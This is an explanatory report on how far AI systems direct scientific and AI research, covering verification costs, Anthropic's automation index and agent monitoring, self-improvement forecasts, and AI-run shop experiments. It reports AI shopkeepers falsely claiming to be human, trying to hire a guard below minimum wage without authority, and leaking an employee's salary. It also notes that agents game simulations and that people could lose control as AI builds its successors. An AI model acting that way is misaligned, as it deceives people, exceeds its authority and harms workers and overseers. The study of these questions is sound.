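To test whether AI systems produce similar hypotheses, Bisht and colleagues gave 12 leading models from four companies 50 papers on materials science and 52 on biology. In one task, the models had to infer a paper's hypothesis from a summary of its experiments. This has a definite answer, so the models should agree. In the other, they read the whole paper and proposed new hypotheses to extend it, where variety is desirable. Each model did each task ten times per paper.

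The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical in direction. On the open-ended task in materials science, the average similarity was 0.72 between repeated answers from one model and 0.64 between answers from different companies' models. In biology the figures were 0.76 and 0.69. The researchers also estimated how many distinct ideas each set of answers contained. In materials science, ten answers from one model contained 2.9 distinct ideas and ten answers from ten models contained 3.6. In biology the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. Using ten models instead of one therefore produced about a fifth to a quarter more distinct ideas.

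A laboratory that consults several AI systems for independent opinions should take this overlap seriously. But a paper limits which extensions make sense, so ten human experts might also produce overlapping proposals, and without their answers it is hard to say whether 3.6 is low. The experiment also doesn't identify the cause. Bisht and colleagues say only that the results are consistent with the effects of preference training. To establish that preference training is the cause, researchers would have to compare the same models before and after it.

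### Does the model matter more than the scaffold?

Bisht and colleagues argue that adding critics, memory or better tools may not correct these weaknesses. They cite *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), which covers more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields. Of the variation in success that the analysis could explain, the reasoning ability of the base model (the language model inside the scaffold) accounted for 41.4% and the scaffold for 1.5%. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the recorded runs and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26% of cases.

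The comparison suggests that surrounding a weak model with software is unlikely to turn it into a scientist. It also supports a reply to Bisht and colleagues. If success depends mostly on the base model, and base models keep improving, the agents should improve with them. But the figures depend on what the study compared. Scaffolds that are very similar will explain little of the variation in results, even if a very different one would help a great deal.

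Bisht and colleagues respond that a larger model trained on the same literature and preferences will repeat the consensus more fluently. They cite a controlled study by Bianchi and colleagues in which people and AI together produced the best scientific work and quality fell under full automation. They also address the objection that human scientists are biased too. They argue that science corrects individuals through peer review, replication and rivalry, and that more AI systems would add little correction if they all think alike.

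People quickly corrected the AI results of autumn 2026. Mestre challenged the enzyme claim within days, and OpenAI withdrew the three faulty manuscripts within a day. People will be able to make such corrections only as long as some of them know the subject and can follow what the AI has done.

### What it costs to find out that an idea is wrong

Bisht and colleagues make one large exception to their argument, for mathematics. They don't dispute claims of autonomy there, where a program such as Lean confirms a proof or reports the error within seconds. For a battery material, a calculation that takes hours only estimates whether the material is stable. Making the material can take months, and an expert then has to interpret the measurements.

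As an illustration, suppose that 1% of an AI's ideas are right. A confirmed result then costs $1,000 if each check costs $10, and $5 million if each check is a $50,000 experiment. To bring the $5 million down to $250,000, the AI would have to be right 20% of the time. In mathematics, where checks are cheap, an AI can make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas, but in a laboratory it needs good judgement about which ideas to test. Cheap checks also help developers train the model, because a computer can reward it for every correct proof.

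Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, reach a similar conclusion about laboratories. If ideas take almost no effort to produce, they will pile up waiting for laboratory experiments. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, despite better computational drug design. The researchers expect faster progress in fields where computers can check the results. Simulations can filter out bad ideas, but they are often crude, and agents are good at finding ways to score well in a simulation without solving the real problem.

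Protein design lies between these extremes. Claude designed proteins for targets that Anthropic chose, and Adaptyv, a company that measures how tightly proteins bind, tested them using an automated process. The results are Anthropic's own and haven't been peer reviewed, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* points out, but outside laboratories did the measuring. Such a test shows whether a protein binds, which is much easier to establish than whether it treats a disease. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where checking is relatively fast.

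Checking can be fast. Specialists certified the Riemann proof in a day, although it runs to 17 million lines of Lean code and no human yet fully understands it. Lean confirms only that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, so they also had to confirm that the statement was the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that two independent tools did this and that separate programs then checked the proof.

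Even in mathematics, checking is easy only when somebody has translated the argument faithfully into formal code and released it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took 88 hours to solve its version of the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code didn't correspond to the written proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In October the company also claimed a result about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee examined it, so outsiders can't check it.

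An unchecked proof can influence research. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had simplified his work. In late November the proof was still unverified, and he didn't know whether anyone understood it. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) relays his remarks from the Financial Times. If the proof is wrong, the work that relies on it may have to be redone.

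### What would show direction passing to the AI

A correct answer is poor evidence of who directed the work. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) offer a more useful test in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. People direct research if they set the standards for judging an AI's proposals, can state their own reasons for adopting one, keep real authority to reject it, and overrule it openly. Heidari and Mohseni want people to keep this role even if AI becomes better at research, because deciding what is worth knowing depends on values as well as skill.

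A laboratory's records could show whether its staff still met these conditions. The AI would be taking over direction of the research if the only reason staff could give for the next experiment was that the AI had recommended it. It would have taken over more if it also chose which questions to pursue and when to abandon them, and the laboratory's funders routinely approved its plans unchanged.

A funder could test whether an AI can direct research well by giving it and several established research groups the same budget and a broad field, such as the ageing of muscle. The AI would have to choose a question without a shortlist, decide which experiments to pay for and drop the lines of work that failed. Before it started, independent scientists would write down the questions they would have chosen. Some years later, judges who didn't know who had picked each question would assess how valuable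 the answers had been. If the AI did well with questions that the scientists had passed over, that would be strong evidence that it could direct research, though funders might still be unwilling to let it, which would become clear when they set the next budget.

Mathematicians could run a cheaper version now. If OpenAI published its prompts, they could separate the problems people posed from any the model posed, and track which answers other mathematicians used over the next few years. If mathematicians used the answers to the model's own problems more, the model would be showing good judgement about what to study. None of the laboratory systems has had much chance to show that yet.

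## What AI's share in building AI shows about direction and self-improvement

AI research offers more evidence about direction than laboratory science does, because most of its experiments run on computers and AI companies keep detailed records of who did what. AI R&D automation means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. Companies now publish figures on how far this automation has gone, partly because each improvement could speed up the next.

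### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers it as a way for the public to track how much of AI R&D is done by AI. The index's scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which splits the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5.

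| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 Not used | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 Marginal | Looks things up, suggests ideas, polishes text | The same work in the same way as before |
| 2 Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive, and review everything |
| 3 Collaborates | Large chunks of the task | Direct closely, make the decisions and join the pieces |
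| 4 Leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the output |
| 5 Autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. None was at level 5, where an AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution without a person.

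Level 4, "leads", describes how much of a task the AI does more than who chooses the task. The AI decides how to do most of the work, but a person has asked for it and can reject the result. An AI in the drug laboratory would be at level 4 if it designed and analysed a whole experiment to answer a scientist's question about whether a compound harmed the liver, even if it had no say in which compounds the laboratory pursued.

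The share of work that AI leads can also rise without people leading any less. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that staff use Claude for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. If people led 100 units of work and AI then led 35 new units, AI would lead 26% of the total while people still led 100 units.

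The ratings are also a weakness, because Anthropic had its own models make them from Slack messages and other internal records. A model might overrate its own contribution or mistake a confident progress report for finished work, and Epoch AI calls even its own ratings "quite subjective". A constant bias would distort the level more than the rise, but staff may also have changed how they write about Claude between February and August, which could distort the rise too. Outside researchers could check for these problems by rating a sample of the same records without seeing the model's scores. Anthropic says it will let independent evaluators monitor the index.

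On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, software does nearly all the monitoring of AI agents, though staff can still approve the finished work. In August about 30,000 agents were working there at any moment. Mint reports that an automated monitor checked every action before it went ahead and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and passed about 50 of them to people.

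In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had intervened in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. This doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are less independent than Claude, because OpenAI and Anthropic measure progress differently. If a researcher corrected an agent halfway through a task, OpenAI would presumably count an intervention, whereas Anthropic could still count the task as one that Claude led.

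### How long a task can AI finish?

Forecasters have relied more on a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The best-known figures come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR hired programmers and timed them on a set of software tasks. One task, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took people about eight hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

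At a 50% success rate, the horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for a Claude model a year later, and 12 hours for another a year after that. Anthropic says the horizon has recently doubled about every four months and that models could do tasks of several weeks in 2027. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, close to the limit of what its tasks can measure. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to a 40-hour working week in a little over five months.

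A model that fails half the time still needs somebody to check its work. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The tasks also leave out much of what researchers do, such as Epoch AI's example of coordinating five projects with a million lines of code and no clear criterion for success. A longer horizon lets AI do more between instructions, which widens its scope, but it is weak evidence about direction because METR chooses the tasks and how to score them.

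### Choosing the next step

Anthropic came closer to testing direction by using records of its researchers' sessions with Claude. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, for instance while trying to find out why a training run kept crashing. It gave various models the session up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which was also given the session's outcome, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. By April 2026, Mythos Preview won 64% of the time.

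The 64% comes from moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so it doesn't mean that Claude chooses better than people in general. In a footnote, Anthropic reports that the models won only about 20% of the time in the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong. If both figures held for one model, it would match researchers overall only if about two thirds of their decisions were detours (0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 ≈ 0.50). Researchers at a leading AI company presumably do better than that. The results support asking Claude for a second opinion but not letting it decide alone.

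In another experiment, Anthropic gave agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

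Agents did worse when experts judged the research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may favour their own way of answering a question. Still, the contrast fits Bisht and colleagues' argument that AI does much better in the natural sciences once somebody has defined a numerical measure of success.

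### Three futures, with and without people in charge

*When AI builds itself* sets out three scenarios, which differ in whether people keep direction of AI research.

In one scenario, the trend stalls and today's abilities spread through the economy. This could happen because more computing power and data may not produce the judgement that makes a great researcher, or because the world may run short of chips and electricity. People would stay in charge because AI couldn't replace them. Anthropic thinks this scenario is unlikely, since none of the trends it measures has slowed so far.

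In another scenario, AI does most of the development while people set the research directions and judge the results. Anthropic thinks its evidence points to this scenario. In the most extreme scenario, AI systems design and build their own successors, the supply of computing power determines the pace of development, and people mostly oversee and verify. Anthropic is least sure what would happen to alignment in that scenario. Flaws that are rare in today's models could grow as each model built the next, until people lost control.

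Anthropic says that setting direction is less than a tenth of the work of AI research. By its account, big new ideas arrive years apart, and in between researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude is good at. If setting direction were 5% of the work, a researcher who did nothing else could direct 20 times as much work. This is Anthropic's reply to the objection that choosing problems is the part of research that matters most, so AI that can't do it will remain an assistant.

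That figure is a ceiling, because the experiments also need computing power and somebody has to read the results. Anthropic has already run into Amdahl's law, as human review of code has become a bottleneck and staff have more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue. People can also lose some of their direction over the work without anybody deciding to hand it over, because somebody who oversees 20 times as many projects has a twentieth of the attention for each. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore".

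### When acceleration would sustain itself

A company whose AI speeds up research won't necessarily keep getting faster. Good ideas become harder to find, so it normally needs more researchers and chips just to maintain its pace. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI's own contribution is enough to speed up progress, with no growth in human labour or computing power from outside. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for it from three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another:

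return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return by comparing growth rates. Efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1.

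They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Their estimate for the last term is 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2). The condition holds if each point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research over 15% more productive.

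To see why 15% is the threshold, suppose a company doubles the efficiency of its algorithms. Further improvements are harder, and with a return of 1, the company needs twice the research effort to keep the same percentage rate of progress. Its new model is 4.5 points better. If each point adds about 15% to research effort, that effort roughly doubles and progress continues at the same rate. If each point adds only 9%, effort grows by a factor of about 1.5, and progress slows unless the company adds more people or chips.

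The 9% is Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of the real figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% a point. Gains in staff productivity also overstate gains in research effort, because research needs computing power as well as labour.

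The threshold is just as uncertain. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is that algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold. That would raise the return to research to about 2.1 (ln 10 / ln 3) and lower the threshold from their 9% to about 7%. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort were growing fivefold a year while algorithms still improved threefold, the threshold would rise to about 23%.

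So the calculation can't rule out that the loop is already strong enough, though the most likely errors in the 9% figure make it too high. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Their calculation also leaves out the revenue from better models, which pays for chips and data for the next ones. This second loop is slower, but the two together could pass the threshold even if better algorithms alone did not.

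The condition has no separate term for who directs the research. Human direction matters if research has to wait for people's decisions, because better AI then adds less to research effort and the middle term falls. If decisions take little time, acceleration could sustain itself while people still chose the aims. Progress could also slow even after an AI had taken over every decision, because ideas had become too hard to find or chips too scarce. By this condition, a machine able to design better machines might not set off an intelligence explosion, though I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would.

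### Better at improving AI, but at what else?

The loop requires AI to get better at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow capability, as distinct from the broad capabilities that raise output in the rest of the economy. An AI could become very good at making code run faster and still be no better at deciding which drug to develop. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, mainly in software, mathematics and other areas where a computer can check the answer.

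Anthropic gives each new model the narrow task of speeding up the code for training a small AI model as much as it can. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against treating these results as a speed-up of real training, because they depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

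Even within AI research, a narrow ability may produce only a temporary spurt of growth. By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only one of two processes that each use half the computing power in training, training can become at most twice as efficient. Some processes are also near a natural limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

A shortage of chips may also slow progress in algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic progress has been faster in large training runs than in small ones. If new algorithms help mainly in larger runs, a company that automated its research but couldn't get more chips would soon run out of gains.

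A narrow acceleration might still spread to other work. AI working only to raise a benchmark score could discover how to make models learn on the job from a few examples. Such models could pick up the unwritten knowledge of a hospital or a drug company much faster than today's can. If the acceleration stays narrow, AI companies could progress faster while the economic changes forecast for AI that does nearly all work remain far off.

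### Did Anthropic's pace double?

Until the autumn of 2026, there was a reasonable case that AI wasn't speeding up AI research much. The best scores on Epoch AI's index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, but Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links this to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. People developed that method, so the faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI is improving AI. In the spring of 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration.

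Anthropic agreed at the time, estimating that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed, or around 40-fold if staff really were four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* finds this hard to believe. It guesses that making researchers work five times as fast would be enough to double progress, and that the AI Futures Project's model would put the required speedup at about eightfold.

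METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

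METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that this number is very uncertain. If it is right, the pace would have risen only about 1.2-fold without AI (1 + 0.2 × 0.9).

The doubling could be an overestimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may mostly reflect narrow capability. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR says the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic's estimates were somewhat lower, including 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released.

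Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the removal makes the work harder to check, but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. It also criticised Anthropic's public risk report in August, which it found "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

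Staff using the newest internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Staff answered quickly in informal Slack polls, and speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company equally. If the true gain is below twelvefold and the pace has still nearly doubled, Anthropic's earlier requirement of around 40-fold was probably far too high, and the guesses of five and eight look more sensible. This wouldn't follow if AI had helped mainly in ways that staff productivity doesn't capture, such as producing better training data.

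We also can't tell from the polls whether the loop sustains itself. At 15% a point, productivity has to double about every 4.5 points for the loop to sustain itself. If the newest model scores 4.5 points more than Mythos 5, the reported rise from sixfold to twelvefold is just enough. If it scores 9 points more, the rise is only about half of what is needed.

A loop below the threshold can still double the pace. With 9% a point, the three terms multiply to about 0.56. A loop of that strength can't sustain acceleration, but it amplifies growth that comes from outside. If staff and experimental computing power kept growing steadily and training compute stayed fixed, algorithms would eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as with no loop (1 / (1 − 0.56)). METR's result is therefore about what one might see from a loop well below the threshold, in a company still hiring people and buying chips.

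People were still directing this work. Anthropic's staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI's assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions will soon matter more. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training models. Earlier in the year, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had faulted Anthropic for overlooking that AI research could speed up substantially before anyone fully automated it. That now seems to have happened. AI working on a wide range of tasks under human direction was enough to produce most of a twofold acceleration, at least on the kinds of task the index covers.

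### Forecasts that depend on the loop

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* forecasts a much stronger loop. It extends the trend in time horizons until AI is a "superhuman coder", which then helps automate the rest of AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's report, the blogger thezvi puts Anthropic's acceleration several months ahead of that scenario. He adds that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors by itself, would arrive in less than a year.

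Sceptical forecasts have not done well lately. According to thezvi, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has probably already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its safety policy. METR also found no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

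Longer-range forecasts vary widely. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

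The step from a doubled pace to AI that builds its successor is the weakest part of the fast forecasts. Time horizons and Anthropic's index both come from tasks with a clear goal. There is much less evidence about choosing goals, and it is less favourable to AI. *AI 2027* could still be right, because AI's judgement may improve along with its other abilities, as Anthropic suspects it will. But a trend in the length of software tasks can't show when that will happen.

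Measures the companies already have could provide better evidence. Epoch AI's list includes decisions that require taste, such as whether to scale up a new training recipe. If Anthropic published the ratings for those tasks separately, a rise to level 4 or 5 would be much better evidence about direction than the overall 26%. Anthropic could also repeat its next-step test on moments when the researcher had chosen well, to see whether the models' 20% rises towards 50%.

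Testing the loop itself would take several more model generations. If progress kept speeding up while Anthropic's staff and computing power grew no faster than before, the AI Futures Project's forecast would look much stronger. If the pace levelled off at about twice the old rate, that would fit a loop below the threshold. If it fell back, AI had probably used up the easy improvements. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed, though the company may again not disclose the causes.

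## Whether firms hand over the running of work or only its tasks

AI companies know their own models well and do most of their work on computers, so they may delegate more than other firms. The best public data on other users come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports for which Claude classifies samples of its conversations with people.

### Assistance and delegation

The index sorts conversations into augmentation, where the AI assists a person, and automation, where the person delegates the task. In augmentation, the user works with Claude to learn something, develop a piece of work over several rounds or get feedback. In automation, the user gives an order ("translate this document") and then adds nothing or only brief corrections ("make it more casual").

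In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business uses through its API, which lets a company's own software call the model, followed the automation pattern, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai, where people chat with the model. The trade site PPC Land reports that augmentation rose from 52% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 53% in February 2026. Business use has shifted the same way, but accounts differ on how much. Anthropic (2026) describes a slight increase in augmentation in both kinds of traffic, while PPC Land reports a sharp fall in automated API use and links it to how workflows are classified. The 77% figure is therefore out of date, but business use is probably still not mostly collaborative.

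Automation in this sense is a poor measure of who directs the work. If an insurer's software sends Claude 10,000 forms with the same instruction, the insurer has delegated a task but still makes every decision about it. A manager who discussed the team's plans with Claude every morning and always accepted its advice would count as using augmentation, even though Claude would in effect be running the team.

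In June, Anthropic (2026) published a more useful measure, which rates from 1 to 5 how much Claude decides for itself. Translations score low because the text largely determines the answer, while websites and presentations score high. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, than in chat and Cowork, its product for longer office tasks. About two thirds of that difference came from people leaving more decisions to Claude in the same kind of work. For example, the median blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat and Cowork but one human prompt in Claude Code. The difference was still 0.26 points when Anthropic compared only sessions using its Sonnet models. People may therefore delegate more because a product makes it convenient, even if the AI is no better.

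People also stayed involved where the work was more valuable. In conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as in the worst-paid third, but users also took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory pointed out in Fortune (2026) that there is no job in the US Labor Department's database for which Claude yet handles every task.

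All of this describes one company's customers, who may not be typical of AI users, let alone of firms. The API figures cover only traffic that goes directly through Anthropic. The ratings come from Claude, which has no information on whether anybody used the work afterwards.

### Who makes the plan

A separate study by Anthropic, which publishes the index, comes closer to measuring who directs the work. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to Claude or the user. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished, while execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write.

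On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude therefore had wide scope but worked mostly under human direction, although its 30% share of planning is more than an analysis tool would have. When Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per human prompt, twice as many as when the user kept control of execution.

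Users who knew the subject got more from the agent. A prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Sessions ended in verified success, such as code that passed its tests, 28 to 33% of the time for users with at least intermediate expertise and 15% of the time for novices. McCrory similarly says in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude can summarise a field of research in minutes, but the value of the summary depends on the user's ability to evaluate it.

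If this is right, a firm that wants to delegate more work has a reason to keep competent people in charge of it. But the model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a user may look more expert because the session went well. The study also leaves out sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity, and people have probably handed over more of the planning in those sessions.

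### An AI in charge of a shop

Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs have tested a more complete handover with a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, a Claude model called Claudius ran the shop alone. It lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the second phase Claudius ran on newer models, could always see what it had paid for an item, and could compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. New instructions also required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Prices rose, delivery estimates became longer but more realistic, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic thinks the required procedures were among the most useful changes. But staff had also grown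 tired of pressing for discounts, and so many things changed together that the results can't show how much the newer models contributed.

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, which helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. A firm that replaces a human supervisor with another copy of the AI may therefore gain very little protection against the AI's mistakes.

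Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for the following January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It also believed an employee's unsupported claim about a vote and announced that a colleague was now the real chief executive. The project's overseers had to take back control. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them act more like an obliging friend than a shopkeeper.

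Andon Labs went further in 2026 by opening a shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, then gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to run the business, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the stock, set prices and shifts, interviewed job candidates and hired painters. But Andon Labs legally employs the staff, and its people handle personnel matters, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*.

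The shop was down $62,000 after four months. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which summarises New York Times reporting, says Luna approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop, and posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel. One employee said, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation." In August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder.

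The loss alone is weak evidence against AI managers, because four months' rent came to $30,000 and a new shop under a human manager might have lost money too. The errors are more informative. An owner would worry about a manager who forgot the rules and never refused a request, even if the shop made money. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told the Times that the experiment shows businesses shouldn't give AI full control.

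A café in Stockholm seems to have started better. Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over operations. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described the results after two weeks, which is too short a time to tell whether they came from good management or customers' curiosity.

Simulations can run for longer and repeat the same test. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, a model manages a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. In the company's 2025 paper, the best models usually made a profit, but every model failed in some runs, for example after misreading a delivery schedule. A simulation can't include every unexpected event a real shop would face, which is partly why Anthropic set up a real shop.

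In the real shops, the AI decided many of the next steps, but the owners chose the business and could take back control of it. A firm that copied this arrangement would hand over daily management, as a board does to a chief executive.

### More code but few more products

Firms have delegated much more software work than shop management to AI because software is easier to check than a shop manager's judgement. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. MIT Sloan's article on the study, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, adds that downloads didn't rise to match.

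At the top of that range, coding activity per release was about 2.2 times its earlier level (2.8/1.3). Some of the extra code may have made the releases larger or better. The rest may have been waiting for review, or developers may have thrown it away. We can't tell which from downloads, because users have limited time and may not install more programs just because more exist.

Activity is also easy to inflate. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers who were required to double their output. Such a target gives developers a reason to split one change into several, whether or not AI helps them, so releases are a better measure of what a firm gains.

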